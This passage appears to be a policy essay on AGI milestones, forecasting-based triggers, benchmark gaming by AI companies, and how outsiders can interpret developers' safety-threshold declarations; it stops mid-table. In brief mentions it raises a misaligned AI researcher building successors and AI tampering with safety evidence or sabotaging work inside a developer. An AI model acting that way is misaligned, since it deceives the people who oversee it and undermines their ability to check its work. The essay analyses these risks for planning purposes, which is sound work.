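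### A toy Ferrari and a two-hour conversation

Metaculus's stronger question is the best one to check because its conditions are the most specific. A single system has to satisfy all four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves their wording as of March 15, 2026.

1. **Exam questions: met.** The system must average at least 90 percent on a set of multiple-choice questions that Hendrycks and others published in 2020. OpenAI's o1 passed that mark in 2024.
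2. **Programming: probably within reach.** It must solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 benchmark, on the first try. Today's models do much harder programming, but developers have stopped quoting scores on APPS, and leaked answers or faulty tests could distort any new score.
3. **Conversation: disputed.** It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but those were five-minute text chats.
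4. **The car: apparently unmet.** Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.

Whether an AI has passed the conversation test may stay disputed for a long time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that even the shorter test in the weaker question was that question's hardest condition, because it was the only one with an opponent. Developers also train their models to admit to being AI, so passing might require a special version that no company has much reason to build.

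The question resolves only when all four conditions are met, and the last is probably the one involving the car. But a system doesn't need robotic skills to automate AI research or help plan an attack. Someone who waited for the question to resolve could still be waiting for progress in robotics long after the dangers they cared about had arrived.

Other people think the question is too easy. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market on the prediction site Manifold, puts the chance that it is at 76 percent. The market's creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself could still pass. *None of these indicators actually imply…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about the weaker question. Somebody could take an existing language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on SAT problems, ambiguous sentences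 and Montezuma's Revenge. The result, one of snewman's degenerate solutions, would count as a unified system because the same weights would do everything, but it would be neither very general nor dangerous.

The weaker question has already stayed open past one forecast date. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that Metaculus forecasters once expected it to resolve on October 18, 2025, but AI Forecast Ledger was still filing news under its entry for the question in late November 2026. One trader bet against the forecast because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule. A trader who had judged AI by its usefulness instead would probably have lost money.

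The way the stronger question resolves makes it worse as an alarm. Under Manifold's copy of the rules, it can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day somebody first described the system in public, even if the judgment came much later. This is sensible for scoring forecasters, but the world could learn in 2029 that AGI arrived in 2027.

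### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

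Journalists reported OpenAI's position differently. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI isn't officially calling it AGI. If an organization had promised to change its strategy when OpenAI announced AGI, its staff could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had done so.

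Two weeks later, Legg said it was premature to declare AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The new DeepMind Institute, which Legg and Hassabis direct with a colleague from Google, defines AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In its launch essay, the institute acknowledges that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but expects developers to close those gaps soon.

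The disagreement is older than Astra. An early definition from 1997, which METR quotes in an explainer, required AI both to rival the brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Someone writing then could reasonably assume that these abilities would arrive together, and that a machine with general knowledge would also learn efficiently, hold down a job and do whatever else an ordinary person can do.

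*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, by Musser, describes a range of views among researchers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do open-ended things that nobody had trained them to do. Those models were barely articulate, but they were general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at a narrow task. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks true intelligence shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term "AGI", has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

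These people mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about which of those capabilities count as AGI, so more evidence won't settle the question.

Whether a model is called AGI is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release because of that threshold, and Brockman's opinion about AGI did not affect the safeguards. A security team that was waiting for AGI would have missed the cybersecurity finding, which was the part of the announcement relevant to its work.

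### Would the company rather fire its people?

The AI Futures Project avoids most of these arguments by using narrower milestones. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that Automated Coder is reached when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superhuman AI Researcher is reached when the developer would choose an all-AI staff over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

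The forecast "Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027" is more useful to a planner than "AGI in 2027" because it leaves out toy cars, convincing small talk and consciousness, and because it points to particular preparations. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely bad, and that China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. Someone who accepts these claims knows to work on alignment, security or an agreement to slow down.

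These milestones are still hard to observe. A developer with excellent AI researchers will normally keep its human researchers too, so it never has to choose between them. It could run a small test by giving people without AI and AI without people the same research problem and computers for a month, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the result. Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers is similar, though its limit on cost makes it slightly easier to check. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds even to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

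The milestones also come late. If the danger is using a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher, learning that one exists leaves no time to prepare. The Automated Coder milestone should come earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Before METR's report on research speedup at Anthropic, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On November 10, all the update's authors said one would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

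They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste," roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
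| Extend how much research speedup each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI | February 2027 |

The results are fairly close together, but they are not independent, because most of them rest on figures from a single company. If METR overestimated the speedup at Anthropic, several of these dates are too early. The last method also relies on a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues suggest some explanations for the failure but admit that they couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main finding.

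I would be wrong to call that a reason to ignore it.

A planner who needs a year to respond can't wait for the group to work out why its old model failed, because the milestone would arrive first according to most of these methods.

### Acting on the forecast instead of the event

A partial remedy for all these milestones is to act when the forecast changes instead of waiting for the event. A public forecasting question with a set date is useful for this even if its conditions are imperfect, because its probability changes years before it resolves. The trigger in OpenAI's 2018 charter already had the right form, since "a better-than-even chance" within two years is a forecast.

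A better-than-even chance is often too much to wait for, though. Suppose preparing costs C, and being unprepared when the milestone arrives costs L. If preparation would prevent that loss, it is worth starting when:

p(T) > C / L

Here p(T) is the probability that the milestone arrives within T, the time the response takes. If being caught unprepared is five times as bad as preparing, the organization should start preparing when p(T) reaches 20 percent.

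In February 2025, Metaculus's stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of April 2030, with a 25 percent chance of arrival by October 10, 2026. An organization that needed 20 months to respond, and planned to start once the chance of AGI arriving within that time reached 20 percent, would have started at once.

By March 2026, however, the median had moved back almost two and a half years, to September 2032, while METR's time horizon for the best models had risen from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Forecasters may have been thinking about the car or the Turing test, and some of them were new. The later date probably didn't reflect a change in the danger, and an organization that stood down in response would have done so eight months before Anthropic declared its research threshold met.

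Forecasts of narrower milestones would have worked better as triggers this year. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029, nearly four years away. In April he moved it to mid-2028, a little over two years away. An organization whose rule was to start when the median was less than two and a half years away would have started in April, seven months before the November update. However, a good cutoff is easy to choose in hindsight, and this is only one person's forecast.

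Forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months mostly took six to 18. An organization that relies on superforecasters should therefore use a lower cutoff than the formula gives.

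It should also specify whose forecast counts, for which question, and how long a change has to last. Waiting for the next quarterly update would filter out some overreactions. But if the milestone is due in July 2027, as one of the November methods implies, waiting three months for confirmation would use up more than a third of the remaining time.

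## How do commercial incentives distort milestones?

Company leaders have a financial interest in how fast AI seems to be improving, and their companies also produce many of the measurements that other people plan around. This creates a risk of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tend to break down once officials try to use them for control. In a more familiar example, exam marks are a fair guide to students' understanding until teachers start drilling students for the exam, after which marks can rise without anyone understanding more.

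### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

A benchmark record or a solved mathematics problem brings a developer customers, recruits and investors. The developer therefore has reason to reach such milestones early and describe them generously. Dangerous capabilities can lead to tighter security or a delayed release, so the developer has reason to test for them late and interpret the results narrowly. Some abilities create both incentives. A model that finds flaws in software appeals to companies that want to fix their own code, but it also gives a government grounds to hold back its release.

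A trigger that other people act on is likely to create pressure both to understate and to overstate capabilities. Suppose a ministry announces that any model scoring above 80 on some test will need a license. A developer whose model scores 85 might stop reporting that test, or run it at low reasoning effort. A weaker rival looking for investors might train on similar questions until its model scores 82 and it looks like a frontier company. Outsiders can't tell which developer did what, so the distortions don't cancel out.

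A research group that privately decides to review its plans at a score of 80 gives nobody a new reason to cheat, though it still has to allow for whatever companies were already doing to look good.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

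OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

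That definition protected Microsoft well but would have been a bad safety trigger. Microsoft could have disputed a claim by OpenAI that an unsold model could earn $100 billion, and waiting for the profits would have delayed the signal until years after the capability appeared.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft that would require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its cloud service until AGI was reached. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner.

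OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. The revenue share was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If it applied to all of OpenAI's sales, it would be worth about $10 billion a year at the sales level reached by November 2026. The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding the matter itself, but the announcement didn't say who would choose the experts or what test they would use.

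The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies said they wanted more predictability, which is sensible when billions of dollars depend on a term whose meaning experts dispute. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his remark had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to make that claim, and Microsoft would have had a reason to object.

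### The best of ten tries

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they find more helpful. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that voters will prefer one to the other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena let a few favored companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough for voters to prefer a model over an otherwise equal one 64 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues also entered several private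 variants of their own on the site itself and found that even a few tries could raise the score considerably.

The site's operators replied that any company could submit more models, and that the simulation wrongly treated real differences between variants as luck. A rough calculation partly supports them. If ten identical models each got 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would scatter their scores by about 6 points, and the highest would be about 10 points too high. So most of a 100-point gain would have to come from variants that voters actually preferred.

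Voters may be responding to a model's style, while a planner wants to know what it can do. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site's leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they tightened their rules. A trigger based on the first ranking would have fired because of a model the public couldn't use.

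### Famous problems as benchmarks

Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI companies have also been racing to solve the best-known open problems in mathematics to show what their models can do. Michael Harris of Columbia University told AFP in June that the labs were using mathematics to attract investment, in what he called "a competition to the death" (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). Harris adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that journalists often repeat the industry's publicity uncritically.

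On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against this use of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that a solution was only ever a proxy for understanding. For generations, anyone who solved a famous problem had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. The medalists fear that mass-produced answers will damage the process that turns results into understanding.

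More than 7,200 people had signed within five days. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents replies from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, and Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Goodhart's law therefore already applied before AI companies arrived. Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians can build on formally verified machine proofs as they already build on theorems they haven't fully understood.

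Nguyen's employer is one of the companies in the race, but formal verification addresses much of the worry about hype, because a program that checks every step of a proof will reject a wrong one regardless of publicity. An open problem also has no published solution for a model to memorize. A formally verified solution to an open problem can therefore be a very good measure of what a model can do, even if it is a poor measure of mathematical understanding.

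In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that language models can clearly prove interesting theorems without insights from how people prove them. His account is unusually credible because he has little to gain professionally from admitting this. His research group had been studying how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do it, and the models' success removes one of the main reasons for that work. Gowers, a Fields medalist, also discloses that OpenAI gives him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

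A program that checks a proof can't confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, and it doesn't record how much people helped or how many attempts failed. A planner would want to know all three. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one proof. Finding a proof this way shows a real ability, but not the ability to solve the problem routinely.

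Companies also choose which results to publicize. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that, according to Gowers, almost all of the most celebrated results have been counterexamples, though he says models can also prove difficult statements. Finding a counterexample may suit a system that can try a huge number of candidates, so the famous successes could give a misleading picture of what models do best.

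Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should give academic credit for compelling explanations as well as for new proofs. That would reward understanding more directly, but a compelling explanation would be less useful as a trigger than a new proof, because people can disagree about whether an explanation is compelling.

### What would make milestones harder to game?

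The simplest safeguard is to fix the test in advance, including the pass mark and the number of attempts. On Chatbot Arena, a company could have registered every variant and agreed to publish all the scores. This works only if the company can't quietly withdraw after a bad result. Fixing the test too early is also a problem, since models may reach near-maximum scores before anyone needs the result.

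Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents companies from training on them, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds the questions. In January 2025, Epoch AI apologized for not initially disclosing that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, according to LIMS's *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*. Some people suspected that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. That suspicion isn't evidence of cheating, but prompt disclosure would have let readers consider the funding when judging the scores.

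Outside evaluators have less reason to rate a model too favorably, but they usually need the developer's permission to test it before release. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models before dropping it. Ehsan thinks no voluntary safety agreement can escape the problem that ended this one. Even if the deal had gone ahead, a rival would have been an awkward judge, because it would have been very well qualified but also keen to find faults.

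Rules could require developers to disclose how they ran a test and what it cost. The method matters because the same model got very different scores under ARC-AGI-3's two setups. The cost would help show whether a result came from a single run or from thousands of attempts. Companies may resist because such details can help competitors. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024 but whose methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

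Testers can also repeat a result on the model that customers get, which is how they found the difference between the two versions of Llama 4. But they can do this only after the release, so the check can't cover internal models.

All of these measures work better against exaggeration than against concealment. A developer that wants to avoid crossing a threshold can leave out a test or make little effort to bring out its model's full abilities. To prevent that, a regulator would have to require the tests and let outsiders check how hard the developer tried.

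### Are safety warnings a form of advertising?

Companies that gain from making their models look powerful might also gain from calling them dangerous. A warning that a model could disrupt the world's computer networks implies that the model is very good with computers. Strict regulation could also favor large developers, which can afford lawyers and auditors, over smaller ones that can't. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, notes that people often ask whether talk of danger is just hype or a way for companies to protect their interests.

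The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same month that it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, and investors could easily have taken the declaration as good news about its technology. Amodei had also called for binding regulation that June, when the company was already preparing for the sale.

Some of the companies' actions are harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic kept Model 2 off the market, and OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. Delays like these normally reduce sales, although Anthropic was so short of computing power that it may have lost little. The regulation Amodei wants would also let the government block Anthropic's own models.

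Warnings from people outside the industry are better evidence. On September 16, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported it but couldn't sign because he had worked with the industry. Green argues that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists can. This qualifies them to judge how fast models have improved at mathematics, but not to assess biological weapons or whether a particular regulation would work.

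A company's warning can be both self-serving and true, so a planner shouldn't dismiss it just because the company benefits. It helps to ask what the company gives up by making the claim. It gives up nothing by announcing a benchmark record. Anthropic's declaration in November is harder to judge, since it may have impressed investors but also committed the company to extra security work. METR's assessment five days earlier is a better basis for a decision because it came from outside the company.

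## What can outsiders conclude when a developer says a threshold is crossed?

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic gave it access. Most thresholds at most companies get no such study, so outsiders have to work from what the developer publishes. The developer may announce that it has crossed a threshold, deny it, or publish nothing.

### What only the developer knows

A developer can measure models that nobody else has seen. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites two measurements of Model 2, the unreleased system that Anthropic described in August. On the company's benchmark index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. An outsider who got hold of only the index score would have thought Model 2 was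 a minor update.

The developer writes the threshold, picks the tests and pays for the safeguards if a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

In biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on a task involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the second of its two biological thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable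 and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but wants to know what score would have changed it. Without a pass mark, readers can see that some results are rising but can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

### "Crossed" and "can't rule it out"

The best-known early announcements did not claim that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with weapons, though it could still rule out that the model had passed the next threshold.

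OpenAI did much the same that July, when ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, set below the company's threshold. The company thought a revised model might reach the threshold within a few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

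The difference between "crossed" and "can't rule it out" matters much more to outsiders than to the developer, which applies the same safeguards either way. "Crossed" means that the capability exists and there is no lead time left for that particular danger. "Can't rule it out" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and it may reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities. More than a year after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic had still not resolved the doubt, writing in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having" the capability to help make known biological or chemical weapons.

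Google DeepMind's version is the most useful to a planner because it includes a time estimate. A few months is too short for most responses outsiders need to make, but they can compare it with their own schedule. An outsider who reads "can't rule it out" should take the steps that are easy to reverse and ask the developer for a probability.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic's November 2026 determination about AI research went further than any of these, because the company said it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in the risk factors of its share prospectus, where a company lists what could go wrong for investors. The first version was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner compared the wording of successive versions and the system card released between the last two.

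| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
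| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The October sentence is easy to skim past. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so its lawyers list many things that "may" happen and never do. But in the November 2 version, "in the past not identified" describes something that did happen. Rijo (2026) noticed the new safety language within a day, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article mostly about the company's finances. Anyone who compared the two versions had eight days' notice of the determination.

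The admission also matters for m, the detection time in the rule for counting back from a danger. By Anthropic's own account, m isn't close to zero even for the developer, which has all the data. METR dated the faster trend in Anthropic's scores from October 2025, about 13 months before the determination. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a faster trend meets the threshold only if AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and Anthropic was fairly confident in August that other factors had produced the 2025 speedup.

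Zinner points out that the card and the final filing can both be true, despite looking contradictory, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Some of the confusion comes from a change in the policy's definition. In February, the working definition was the point at which "a model could compress" two years of progress into one. By July, it concerned the company's overall rate of progress, so a report on one model is an odd place to look for it. Mowshowitz objects strongly to the card's finding, which came only four days after METR published its estimate. Whoever is right about Mythos 5.2, someone who read only the card on November 9 would have gotten the wrong idea about Anthropic.

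### A determination about models nobody has seen

Basing the determination on expectations makes it earlier, which is what planners want. Anthropic says that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, since the research behind a change in a benchmark trend is done before the change appears.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim about future models. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw more than the public did, but it says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

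METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. So the four months an organization might have lost by waiting for the declaration is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

An outsider can reasonably conclude only that the people with the best data believed AI-driven doubling was either under way or coming soon enough to meet the threshold. That is a good reason to bring forward plans that depend on the pace of AI progress. It isn't evidence that any particular model is dangerous, and it doesn't indicate how long the acceleration will last.

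### What did Anthropic do about it?

Outsiders could see very little, at least in the first two days after Anthropic's November 10 filing. In it, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Zinner, writing on November 12, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A foundation relying on the policy page would have missed the news that the threshold had been met.

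The policy does list things for Anthropic to do at this threshold, including the security research, the logging of AI development, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its established bug-bounty participants can. But some of this work had started long before. Anthropic recorded in April that it had already launched its planned "moonshot" security projects. So if outsiders later see progress on these items, they will have trouble telling how much the threshold caused.

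The plan to bring in outside evaluators also can't be a response to the November determination, because Mowshowitz was already discussing it on October 28. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be a big improvement on one eleven-week visit.

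The company also did not slow its releases. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models released the day before the filing were faster and cheaper than the previous versions. Mowshowitz had not expected a slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI. If he is right, the company's business goal is something its own safety policy treats as a warning sign.

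One column of Anthropic's policy, which the company does not promise to follow by itself, sets out what the whole industry should be able to show at this threshold. Developers would need a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states couldn't use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. They would have to guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. And because AI might by then be doing much of the safety analysis, they would have to consider whether AI had tampered with the evidence.

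A government can read this as a list of work the company thinks is necessary but won't guarantee, so the determination is more useful to the government than the lack of visible action suggests.

### The threshold that disappeared in two weeks

An outsider who uses a developer's threshold as a trigger also has to watch for changes to the threshold. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

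The first and most important change was that Anthropic removed its threshold for automating entry-level research on February 24. Until then, reaching the threshold required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On February 10, Anthropic had repeated that crossing this threshold was getting harder to rule out. According to GovAI, the new policy kept only the higher research threshold and dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative case.

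Anyone using the entry-level threshold as a trigger lost that signal at an especially bad time, when the threshold was close to being met.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have thought it was more binding.

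GovAI largely accepts this. Its researchers were rather negative at first, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They became more favorable partly because they had never thought a pause was likely, and an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework."

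They also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign to outsiders that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because pausing is expensive. Outsiders won't react the same way if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead anyway.

A company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to stop. If crossing leads mainly to more reports and research, the company can more easily be frank, but its announcement changes less. Anthropic declared its threshold met less than nine months after making that declaration less burdensome. One case can't prove that the new incentives were the reason, but it is what we would expect if the argument for the rewrite is right. Someone who wants information from a threshold, and doesn't expect it to restrain anyone, should probably prefer one that leads mainly to reports and research.

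### Serious but not literal

Mowshowitz says he takes developers' threshold policies seriously but no longer literally. In his review of the August risk report, he predicted that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects a developer to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rules were trying to capture, even if it doesn't technically cross.

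He thinks developers should honor thresholds even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count, because they can always find a rationalization when a release is pending. He accepts that rules sometimes have to loosen, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event.

The February rewrite fits the first half of the prediction fairly well, although the rewrite came before he made the prediction. But Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, so it didn't simply ignore the problem. Anthropic's decision in November also counts somewhat against his prediction. METR had judged the risk from the July models to be low, and Anthropic could have amended the definition a third time, but it declared the threshold met.

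In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It wrote in the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements," according to a comment in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*. Commenters there disagreed about what this meant. One reading is that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The other is that the model posed a specific threat that the policy doesn't cover, and the company dealt with it separately.

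Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and the February version removed even the mention of them. GovAI says Anthropic gave no reason, and guesses that the company no longer considered such attacks likely to be catastrophic. OpenAI does have a cybersecurity threshold, which GPT-6 Astra crossed in the autumn. Anthropic's concerns about Mythos were similar to OpenAI's about Astra, but Anthropic had no published cyber threshold for Mythos to cross. A security team that had chosen "a leading developer declares a cyber threshold crossed" as its trigger would therefore have missed Mythos.

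Outsiders can learn more from what developers do with their models than from what they say about thresholds. Holding back a finished product costs the developer money, is easy to see, and doesn't depend on how anyone has worded a policy.

Thresholds also differ in which risks they cover. GovAI counts 12 companies with safety frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, but frameworks with similar formats can cover different risks. The February rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons as well, and added sabotage by AI systems inside a developer. Outsiders therefore need to read both companies' definitions before comparing their announcements.

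### How much should an announcement change a plan?

What outsiders can conclude depends on how likely the developer was to make the announcement if it wasn't true. To illustrate the effect of incentives, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) that a developer has crossed some threshold.

| | Crossing is costly for the developer | Crossing impresses investors |
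|---|---|---|
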